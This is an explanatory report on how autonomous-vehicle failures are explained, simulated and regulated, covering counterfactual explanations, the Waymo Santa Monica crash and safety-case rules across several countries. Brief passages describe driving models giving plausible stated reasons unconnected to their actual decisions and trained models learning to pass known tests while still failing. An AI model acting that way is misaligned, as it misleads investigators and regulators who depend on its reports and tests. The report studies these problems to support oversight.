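The test case was a simulated car, steered by a neural network, that hits an obstacle on a cluttered track. Without examining the network's internals, the method removes obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the car still hits the same one. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the full track changes the outcome. Both kinds of explanation must leave out any obstacle that isn't needed to produce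 that result.

In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash by themselves, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Taking away obstacle 3 therefore makes no difference, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Taking away 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, although those two alone would not cause it. (Taking away obstacle 6 would prevent it too, but that is no help to anyone.)

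Finding such sets by brute force is slow because 18 removable obstacles have 262,144 possible combinations. The algorithm starts with 50 random removals and notes which ones changed the outcome. It then gives each obstacle a responsibility score of 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the smallest outcome-changing set it belongs to. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone changes the outcome, or ½ if one other obstacle must also be removed. The algorithm removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, then drops any unnecessary ones from the set.

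Yaacov and colleagues tried this on 1,500 simulated failures with 15 to 19 obstacles each, using a simple simulator called LiteRacer and a more realistic one called MetaDrive. Their algorithm needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. On one track it needed 97 runs instead of 447, and on another 324 instead of 340.

They then used the explanations to search for a similar scene in which the car would not fail, with a limit of 400 runs. In LiteRacer, their method always found one, but so did a program that made random changes. In MetaDrive, no method succeeded every time, but theirs did best, ahead of random changes and DeCaF, an older method that learns from earlier passes and failures. Their method also found the scene closest to the original in almost every setting. A closer scene helps an engineer because with fewer changes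 it is easier to see which one prevented the failure.

The method identifies which parts of a scene the network's behaviour depended on, but it doesn't show why the network responded to them as it did. The obstacles on the track stood still and the car had sensed all of them, conditions that rarely hold on a street. Because the method looks only for a change from the original failure, it may label a set "necessary" even if altering that set only makes the car crash into something else.

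It has a practical advantage for crash investigators because it requires a working copy of the software and a simulator but no access to the network's internals. A company could in principle lend the NTSB a sealed copy without revealing the network's design.

### What disappears with an end-to-end model

In Tempe, the log showed investigators that Uber's software had relabelled Elaine Herzberg several times, which led them to the rule that discarded her tracking history after each change. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a path and does not need such labels. If such a model had been driving, the log would have shown it repeatedly planning a path along the lane until just before the impact. Investigators could not have told from this whether the network had failed to detect her, had detected her but predicted that she would stop, or had treated her as something harmless.

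Developers can recover some of this information. They can train a small separate classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal values. If the probe can correctly classify whether a pedestrian is present, those values contain that information, but the network may not have used it to choose the path. Engineers can test this by altering the relevant values and checking whether the path changes, though the alteration may also have other effects.

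Investigators can also judge the car's path without understanding the network. Manas and colleagues describe several projects that translate traffic law into formal logic, so that a program can check whether a recorded path broke a rule. One version, signal temporal logic, also measures the size of the violation, such as how far a car intruded on the required following distance. These checks work for any driving software because they need only the path and the surroundings. They would show an investigator that the car had failed to yield, but would not explain why.

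### Driving models that give reasons

Some recent driving models generate written reasons for their actions. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system by Cai and colleagues that looks up the traffic laws for a scene and passes them to a large language model, which generates recommendations for the planner. Near a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant law and outputs a decision to stop, with an explanation. In *Alpamayo-R1*, published in October 2025, Nvidia, which makes chips and driving software, describes a model that writes a short explanation of which action to take and what in the scene calls for it, then generates a path itself.

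If the reasons a driving model gives for its actions were reliable, they would replace much of what investigators lose with an end-to-end model. But a model can learn to plan good paths and write plausible explanations that have little to do with how it chose those paths. Suppose a car stops behind a van at a crossing and outputs "stopping for the pedestrian". It may have stopped because of the van, in which case it might not stop for a pedestrian when there is no van.

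The easiest way to test a driving model's explanation is to check whether it matches what the car does. Nvidia rewarded its model for this match during training and reported that agreement rose by 37 percent. The check can detect when the model writes "yielding" and the car then accelerates, but not when the model gives a wrong reason for the right action. Training for agreement also might only teach the model to describe its paths better.

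A stronger test is to remove the written reasons and see whether the driving changes. Song and colleagues did this in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, also published in October 2025, with models trained to write their reasoning before planning a path. The models planned almost as well without the written reasoning, but much worse without data on the car's own motion and its route. This suggests that the reasoning had little influence on the path in these models.

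Researchers can also change the scene and check whether the model's explanation changes with it. Xie and colleagues tried a crude version of this test in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (January 2025) by degrading or withholding the camera images. The 12 models they tested often still gave plausible answers about the scene, apparently from general knowledge about roads.

These results apply to particular models, and other designs might do better. For now, a stated reason gives an investigator something to test. In the example of the van, an engineer could erase the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still stops. If it does, the pedestrian was not necessary for the stop but might still have been sufficient to cause it, so the engineer would also have to try erasing the van.

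### The Waymo crash in Santa Monica

A company can also use counterfactual simulation to examine whether a human driver would have done better, which is a different question from why the software acted as it did. Waymo did this after one of its cars, with an automated driving system (ADS) and nobody inside, struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The crash was not fatal.

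According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

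Five days later, in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference would matter a great deal to a child.

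The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact. Waymo's mandatory crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists 6 mph, but that figure also comes from the company. The 14 mph is an estimate from a model of human behaviour.

### How Waymo modelled the human

The model is called NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired and has "eyes on the conflict". Four Waymo researchers, including Scanlon and Kusano, described it in 2022 in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. NIEON takes over the moment a danger appears, waits for a reaction time, and then brakes, swerves or does both.

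The reaction time depends on the situation. The researchers assume that a driver starts out expecting something ordinary, such as a clear road, and abandons that expectation as surprising evidence builds up. People follow set guidelines to mark when the evidence begins and when it becomes plain. A statistical model fitted to records of real driving then converts the interval between those two points into a single reaction time. Each step involves an assumption that can affect the result.

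| What the simulation needs | What NIEON assumes | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before the danger appears | The human was driving exactly as the Waymo was | A driver who would have slowed earlier gets no credit |
| The moment the danger becomes noticeable | A person marks it by hand | A small shift changes the impact speed |
| Reaction time | One estimate for each situation | The result hides the differences between drivers |
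| Braking | A standard curve from human crashes and near-crashes | Some attentive drivers brake harder or more gently |

A rough calculation shows how sensitive the Santa Monica figure is to when braking begins. In the 2022 study, the human's braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The calculation assumes that Waymo used the same values for Santa Monica and that its car braked in the same way. The car must then have begun braking about 4.1 metres before the point of impact to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the human about 2.1 metres before it to slow from 17 mph to 14. At 17 mph, a car covers that 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second.

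The gap between 6 and 14 mph depends on an estimate that an attentive person would have braked a quarter of a second later than the Waymo did. That is quite believable, since computers react fast. But Waymo gave only a single figure for the human driver, 14 mph. The impact would have been at about 11.5 mph if the person had braked a tenth of a second sooner than Waymo estimated, and at about 16 mph if they had braked a tenth of a second later.

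Approach speed matters as much as reaction time. If the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph and braked at the same place, it would have stopped about half a metre short of the girl. Even the slower-reacting human would have stopped in time from 12 mph, though also by a thin margin, assuming the girl came into view when the car was at the same point in the road.

### Careful before, or quick afterwards?

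Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made this objection within days. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argued that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver, who would slow down outside a school at drop-off time before any child ran out. NIEON leaves out such caution. He also told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

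Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that their results should be viewed only as an evaluation of what the Waymo did once a conflict had emerged. Their findings also support Koopman's point. They simulated Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, including 36 potentially avoidable ones in which the car had to respond to someone else's surprising move. The software avoided 20 of the 36 without any emergency manoeuvre, because of how it had already been driving. In the other 16, emergency action prevented 12 crashes with Waymo's software and 10 with NIEON, the modelled human driver. The difference of two came from crashes at intersections. In the seven of these 16 cases that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic, both the software and the modelled human avoided every crash.

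NIEON, the simulated human driver, starts at the same speed as Waymo's software. In one case, the software drove at the speed limit, while the real driver had been travelling just below it. NIEON therefore started faster than the real driver had, and its risk of serious injury was higher than in the original fatal crash.

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, says in the Waymo's defense that the company's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. Many human drivers are neither careful nor attentive, so a car can fall short of Koopman's standard and still be safer than the traffic around it. But Waymo compared its car with an attentive human driver, who might well have noticed the school.

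It is uncertain whether the car kept to the speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that it had probably been speeding moments before the crash, because the limit beside the school is 15 mph. The NTSB says the crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, the car would have left the slower zone about two seconds before the impact. But it had just turned the corner, so it may have been going slower at the boundary, and the NTSB has not published its speed there.

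### Who can check the simulation?

A company that simulates its own crashes controls nearly everything that goes into the result. Waymo had one real safeguard in the Chandler study, which was that an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. But only Waymo could run its software. Waymo has also used the NIEON benchmark to evaluate new versions of that software before release (Waymo, 2022). Because the benchmark leaves out caution, that part of Waymo's testing could too, though the company also uses many other methods.

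Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video of the crash, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. Outsiders could then estimate when a driver might have noticed her. Waymo's blog post describes the crash but does not include the video.

In June 2026, Waymo replaced the model behind the 14 mph figure with ReD (Reference Driver), which it said can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether (Waymo, 2026). That would answer Koopman's main objection. The company released research code for the underlying model under a non-commercial licence, so academics can examine how the human driver is modelled, but the announcement included no new figure for Santa Monica.

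The published evidence for the new model doesn't yet cover a crash like this one, in which a child was hidden behind an SUV. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with people in three situations: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car drifting across the road, and a car turning out of a side road without yielding. None involved a pedestrian. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two situations, then tested it on the third without further changes. Its median reaction times in the third were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers' times. That is impressive for a situation it had not been fitted to, but in the Santa Monica crash, a difference only slightly larger than 0.2 seconds separates an impact at 6 mph from one at 14 mph.

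Federal investigators are better placed to settle the matter because the NTSB has footage from a school surveillance camera, which did not come from Waymo, as well as from the car's cameras. NHTSA wrote in its first summary that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB found that the SUV was waiting in the queue. Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties to the NTSB's investigation. In September 2026 the NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation, with no probable cause.

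NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would examine whether the car was appropriately cautious and how Waymo intends its software to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. The investigation was still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). NHTSA may be able to answer both questions without explaining any trained model's output. For example, if Waymo's software had no rule for slowing down beside a queue of cars outside a school, investigators could learn this from its design documents and test records.

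## What must a company show before its cars may drive themselves?

NHTSA began asking how Waymo's cars should behave outside a school only after one had hit a child there. No federal rule had required Waymo to answer that question before it put the cars on the road. Some US states ask for more in advance, as do Europe, Britain and China. Their rules differ in what evidence a company must provide and who checks it, but none requires the regulator to understand why a trained model gives a particular output.

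### Self-certification and the Cybercab

A US carmaker certifies its vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things like brakes, lights, mirrors and seat belts. No standard tests whether software can do the whole driving task. If a company adds an automated driving system (ADS) to an ordinary car, as Waymo has done, and keeps the steering wheel and pedals, the car can meet the standards like any other.

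Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with an automated driving system, has neither. Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after certifying that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. In its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA notes that the cars lack permanently attached conventional controls and asks how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

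The brake standard requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", but Tesla's Cybercab has no pedal. NHTSA asked about this in one of 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car, since removing them afterwards might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and replied. The public version of its reply is a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

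Tesla has some points in its favour. Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that self-certification is the normal procedure. NHTSA itself proposed in June 2026 to drop the foot-brake requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. But when NHTSA announced the audit, it said the existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them.

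Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had already tried Tesla's approach in 2022, when it certified its own vehicle, which has no manual controls. NHTSA questioned the certification. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Zoox agreed to seek an exemption instead after a stand-off of about two years. It applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards and won approval in July 2026.

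An exemption is the closest thing in federal law to approving a driverless car in advance. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to conclude that it is in the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that met the standards, according to a mid-year review by the law firm Covington (2026). The exemption covers a limited number of vehicles for a limited time.

The Cybercab audit may settle whether Tesla followed the law, but it will show little about how well the car drives. In its brake proposal, NHTSA kept the required stopping distances but set aside whether the software brakes at the right moment, calling that "an independent question". A Cybercab could therefore fail the audit because it lacks a pedal even if it drives well, or pass even if its software would fail to brake for a child.

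NHTSA plans to fill this gap. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and write tests that measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029, and he wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles pass. That certainty is useful to companies, which have to certify their own cars. But when the driver is a trained model, engineers who know the tests can train it to pass them, and it may still fail to stop for a pedestrian who looks unlike the test dummies, such as a man carrying a ladder.

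### What the states ask

California has the most demanding state system. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

To get a deployment permit, a company must define the car's operational design domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain and is designed to obey traffic law. The company must also carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent and give the DMV a summary of its testing, including collisions. Officials can ask for more and can refuse the permit, but the central statement comes from the company, which certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied they are safe for public roads. In April 2025, the DMV opened for comment a rewrite of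 these rules that would add a safety case and a minimum test distance, 50,000 miles for light vehicles, before a company could move on to the next type of permit.

Other states ask for much less. In Texas, where the Cybercab runs, a law passed in 2025 requires companies to get the state's authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. To get it, a company declares, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the system fails. The state does not put the cars through a driving test.

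Driverless lorries have made the subject more contentious. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) described public wariness and lawsuits as the lorries moved from testing into service.

### What became of the 2019 recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to evaluate those assessments, including the plans for keeping operators attentive. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge every state to do the same.

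NHTSA has not made the assessments compulsory. The closest it came was AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed in the last days of the Biden administration, under which companies could have opened their systems to federal review. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to the agency's reasons, quoted by Covington, industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak. The advocates' objection supports the compulsory scheme that the NTSB had wanted, but NHTSA did not replace AV STEP with a compulsory scheme or another voluntary one.

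Arizona put its policy into statute in 2021. A company that runs cars with nobody inside must file a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. The law did not create the expert review, and a company testing with an operator in the seat, as Uber did in 2018, would still not have to show anyone how it made sure the operator watched the road.

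### A short safety case

Several of the newer proposals rely on the safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured argument that a system is safe. The argument starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Real safety cases run to hundreds of pages, but a small example with invented numbers is enough to show how they work.

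Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on lit city streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph. One hazard is a pedestrian who crosses the street outside a crosswalk.

**Claim:** the taxi will not hit such a pedestrian if a careful and competent driver would have avoided them.

**Argument and evidence:**

1. *The car notices the pedestrian at least 40 metres away.* The company recorded 3,000 mid-block crossings on test tracks and streets, and the car noticed the person in time in all of them.
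2. *It slows down even if it gets the label wrong.* A written rule makes the planner treat any unidentified moving object as something that might cross, and the software keeps the object's track when its label changes. Engineers forced wrong labels in simulation, and the car still slowed.
3. *It can stop within that distance.* At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a half-second delay uses up 6.7 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 12.8 metres. The total is about 20 metres, half of what is available.
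4. *The company will find out if any of this is wrong.* The cars upload every hard stop and near miss, and an engineer with the power to withdraw the fleet reviews them.

This is a better basis for a decision than a company's own assurance, because a sceptical reader can challenge each step. Uber could not truthfully have written the second step in March 2018, since its software discarded its record of Elaine Herzberg's path whenever it relabelled her. A reviewer who asked for evidence for that step might have found the flaw before she died.

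The same reader would find several problems with this case. A car that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would still have about a 5 percent chance of recording 3,000 successes without a miss. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 such pedestrians a day could miss one every two days. The recordings may also leave out some kinds of pedestrians, such as people pushing bicycles.

A second sensor helps less if both sensors tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 1,000. The company might argue that both will miss the same person only once in a million crossings, which is true only if their failures are unrelated. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy rain, which falls during 1 percent of crossings, and each sensor misses one person in ten in that rain. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still one in 1,000, but both miss the same person once in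 10,000 crossings, a hundred times as often as the company calculated.

The second step also has a gap, because the rule covers objects that the software cannot identify but not objects that it fails to register at all, as happened for a full second in the Philadelphia crash involving Ford's driver assistance. The whole argument also assumes that the pedestrian is visible from 40 metres, but the girl in Santa Monica came out from behind an SUV. A careful driver might have been going slowly enough to avoid her, so the claim applies to her case even though the evidence does not address it. The company would have to add a step about slowing down where people may be hidden.

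If the company retrains the network in a later software update, the 3,000 recordings describe a model that no longer drives the cars, so someone has to run them again.

The safety case doesn't explain why the network mislabels people. The second step makes a wrong label less dangerous, which may be the only answer the engineers can give. How far a regulator should accept that answer depends partly on who examines the argument.

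### Who reads the safety case?

US Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill introduced in February, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. The safety case would have to contain evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Manufacturers would submit it to the Secretary of Transportation "upon request", the trade publication The Trucker reported.

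PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) summarises what else the safety case would have to cover: the hardware and software, the operational design domain, an analysis of hazards, the competencies the system needs and a cybersecurity plan. Each version of the system would need its own safety case, and the Secretary would have until 30 September 2027 to issue detailed rules.

The bill would be a real improvement on current federal law, which does not require a safety case. But manufacturers could certify their own safety cases, according to an analysis of the draft reported by Smart Cities Dive. The draft would also have barred states and cities from regulating any vehicle with a safety case on file, with a possible exception for rules on vehicles already in use. California could then lose much of its say over which cars may start driving, even if no official had read their safety cases.

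Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, made a similar objection to a House committee in January. Brooks (2026) testified that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities", and that it required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does. Supporters can answer that NHTSA would gain the right to demand a company's safety argument, and that the company would have to write it before selling a car rather than after a crash. That is true, but the company would also choose which tests to report, and a reviewer might not see the document until after a fatal crash.

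The bill went before a subcommittee on 10 February, the last step that Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists. Covington's mid-year review still listed it as under consideration.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. Countries that apply a UN regulation of this kind use type approval, in which an authority independent of the manufacturer decides whether a vehicle type meets the rules. These countries generally accept one another's decisions.

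UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and it must show that the simulations are credible. It must also fit the cars with data storage and continue to monitor and report their performance once they are in use.

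The drafters chose a different approach from Morrison. Japan's representative, who helped lead the work, told the forum in March that the drafts relied on safety management, the safety case and monitoring more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This approach suits trained models better because an assessor can ask about hazards that no standard lists, but it also makes the result depend on the assessor. A fixed stopping test gives the same result in any competent laboratory, whereas two authorities could disagree about whether the 3,000 recordings in the taxi company's argument above are enough.

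The forum adopted a companion global technical regulation for countries that do not use type approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes much the same elements: a safety management system, three kinds of testing, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. The US delegation supported the regulation, but it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes it into a rule of its own.

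### Careful and competent: the British standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer because of them. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted by a phone. It is similar to the test British courts use for careless driving, which is whether someone drove below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

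Under the Act, a vehicle needs government authorisation as self-driving, on top of ordinary vehicle approval. It must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the places and conditions it is authorised for. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for what the car does while it is driving itself.

The Act's standard could be applied to an ADS's average performance over all crashes or to each hazard separately, so much depends on the safety principles. An ADS might be much better than a careful driver at avoiding rear-end collisions but somewhat worse at anticipating a child behind a parked van. It could pass on average but would fail if judged hazard by hazard. Waymo's simulation of the Santa Monica crash also shows how much the performance of a modelled human driver can depend on the model's assumptions.

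Britain has stricter rules than most countries on disclosing safety information. Under the Act, a company responsible for authorised vehicles commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information or withholds relevant information, and the penalties rise if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does. These rules make it riskier for a company to hide a fault it knows about, though they don't make a neural network's decisions easier to explain. The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services from spring 2026.

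### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) came to Europe as driver assistance, so it can be approved even if the software makes mistakes, as long as the driver notices and corrects them. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. EU law also lets one country provisionally approve technology that existing rules do not allow for, if tests show it is at least as safe as those rules require. Other EU countries can then accept the approval on their own territory or wait for an EU-wide decision.

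RDW's long trials make this procedure much more thorough than self-certification. But RDW treats its reasoning as a commercial secret, as Popa reported, so outsiders cannot tell what it counted as proof. For example, they cannot check how many drivers it observed or how long those drivers took to step in when the software went wrong.

The second point matters because supervision has failed before. After people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The European version is more restrictive, so those films do not show that RDW was wrong. RDW's test results might support its decision, but they are not public.

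One design rule did become public. It let the system exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. On 3 November, RDW approved a set of changes that Tesla had requested, which cut the margin to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum fell from 75 km/h to 55. A car at 75 km/h has nearly twice the kinetic energy of one at 55. People can judge a rule like that without understanding neural networks, and the sealed file may contain others that people outside RDW would question just as quickly.

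Approval across the EU needs a vote by the member states in a technical committee. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must agree. The vote that many expected in October did not take place. The committee's agenda for 6 October set aside 25 minutes for further discussion, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). The next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the draft agenda for this meeting was the first to mention a possible vote. At the start of December, the EU had neither approved nor rejected Tesla's system.

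Nearly a dozen countries had by then followed the Dutch in granting approval. Germany's transport minister also backed quick approval throughout the EU, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, objects to the procedure as much as to the car. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC complains that an unelected committee, meeting behind closed doors, could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe on the basis of a single national approval. RDW's defenders could reply that type approval is meant to rest on mutual trust, because having 27 authorities repeat the same tests would waste years. That argument is persuasive for a headlamp, which any laboratory can test again, but less so for a judgement about whether drivers will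 keep paying attention, particularly when the reasons for it are secret.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

China tightened its rules after a crash involving driver assistance. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three university students. Roadworks had closed the car's lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road.

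Xiaomi published a timeline three days later. The car was travelling at 116 km/h with its navigation-assisted driving feature on. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning.

Those figures suggest that the warning left very little room to stop. From 116 km/h, a driver who took one second to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 106 metres. At the speeds in the timeline, the car covered only about 60 to 120 metres between the warning and the impact. Even a driver who reacted promptly might have hit the barrier, though at a lower speed. The timeline, which comes from the carmaker itself, shows when the software responded to the obstacle but doesn't explain why it failed to respond sooner to roadworks that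 a human could presumably have seen from further away.

The next month, China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving", not to use customers to test unfinished features, and to get approval for certain software updates. In September 2025 it published a draft compulsory standard for driver assistance, which it planned to apply from 2027. The draft included requirements for driver monitoring, data recording, and tests on tracks and roads. A test with a closed lane at motorway speed would directly address the situation in the Anhui crash, regardless of what the network had learned about traffic cones.

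The ministry handles automated driving systems separately and more cautiously. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 cars, a Changan limited to 50 km/h and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h, each on specified roads in one city. These limits reduce what a company has to prove, because a car driving at 50 km/h on known roads meets fewer situations that need testing, and a mistake the tests missed is less likely to kill anyone.

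### The regimes side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | What the company must show | Who checks before the cars go into use | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal self-certification | The vehicle meets equipment and crash standards | The company; NHTSA can audit it afterwards | The vehicle, but not whether an ADS drives well |
| US federal exemption, as for Zoox | The vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards | NHTSA | The vehicle without the missing features; numbers and duration are limited |
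| SELF DRIVE Act (a bill, not law) | A safety case for each version of an ADS | The company; the government can ask to see it | The company's own argument and evidence |
| California (ADS) | Test results, limits on use and a declaration that the cars are safe | The DMV, and the utilities commission for passenger services | Mainly documents and the testing record |
| Arizona and Texas (driverless cars) | Written statements about traffic law and safe stops | The state receives the statements but does not test the driving | The company's assurances |
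| UN Regulation 185 (ADS; adopted June 2026) | A safety case, audited safety management and several kinds of tests | An approval authority, in countries that apply the regulation | The argument, the company's procedures and the car's behaviour |
| Britain (ADS; not yet fully in force) | The car drives safely and legally, judged against careful and competent drivers | The government | The car's behaviour and the company responsible for it |
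| EU, Tesla's system (driver assistance) | Compliance with UN Regulation 171, and equivalent safety where rules do not yet exist | RDW, then other countries or an EU vote | Behaviour on track and road, with the reasoning sealed |
| China (driver assistance) | Compliance with national rules; a stricter standard planned for 2027 | The industry ministry | Under the draft standard, driver monitoring, data recording and performance in tests |
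| China (Level 3 ADS) | Safety on specified roads at limited speeds | The industry ministry | One model in a narrow operational design domain |

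## What do regulators do after a crash, and how do they judge the repair?

After a crash, American regulators mostly act in two ways. A state can suspend or restrict a company's permit to run self-driving cars, with immediate effect and until the state is satisfied. NHTSA can press for a recall, but a software recall need not take any cars off the road, because the company can update them wirelessly.

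The table compares six cases, the first five involving an automated driving system (ADS) and the last involving driver assistance. The Uber crash and one of the crashes that prompted the Tesla investigation were fatal.

| Case | Power used | What the company had to show | Time taken | Has the public learned the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Order from Arizona's governor | No stated conditions; Uber returned in another state | Suspended after 8 days; testing again after 9 months | The design rules, but not the changing labels |
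| Cruise, 2023 | Suspension of California permits; recall | That it had met the DMV's requirements | Suspended after 22 days; never restored | Mostly |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Recall, then a federal review of the repair | That the repair was adequate | Repaired 8 weeks after the first known event; review opened a year later | For the original fault, but not for all later ones |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Recall, then a restriction on California permits | That its cars handle roadworks and emergency vehicles | Restricted after 6 days; still in force in early December | Only in outline |
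| Avride, 2026 | Federal investigation and recall | That it had updated its software | Recall 15 weeks after the investigation opened | No |
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility (driver assistance) | Federal investigation | Not yet decided | Opened in October 2024; unresolved in July 2026 | No |

### Uber's return

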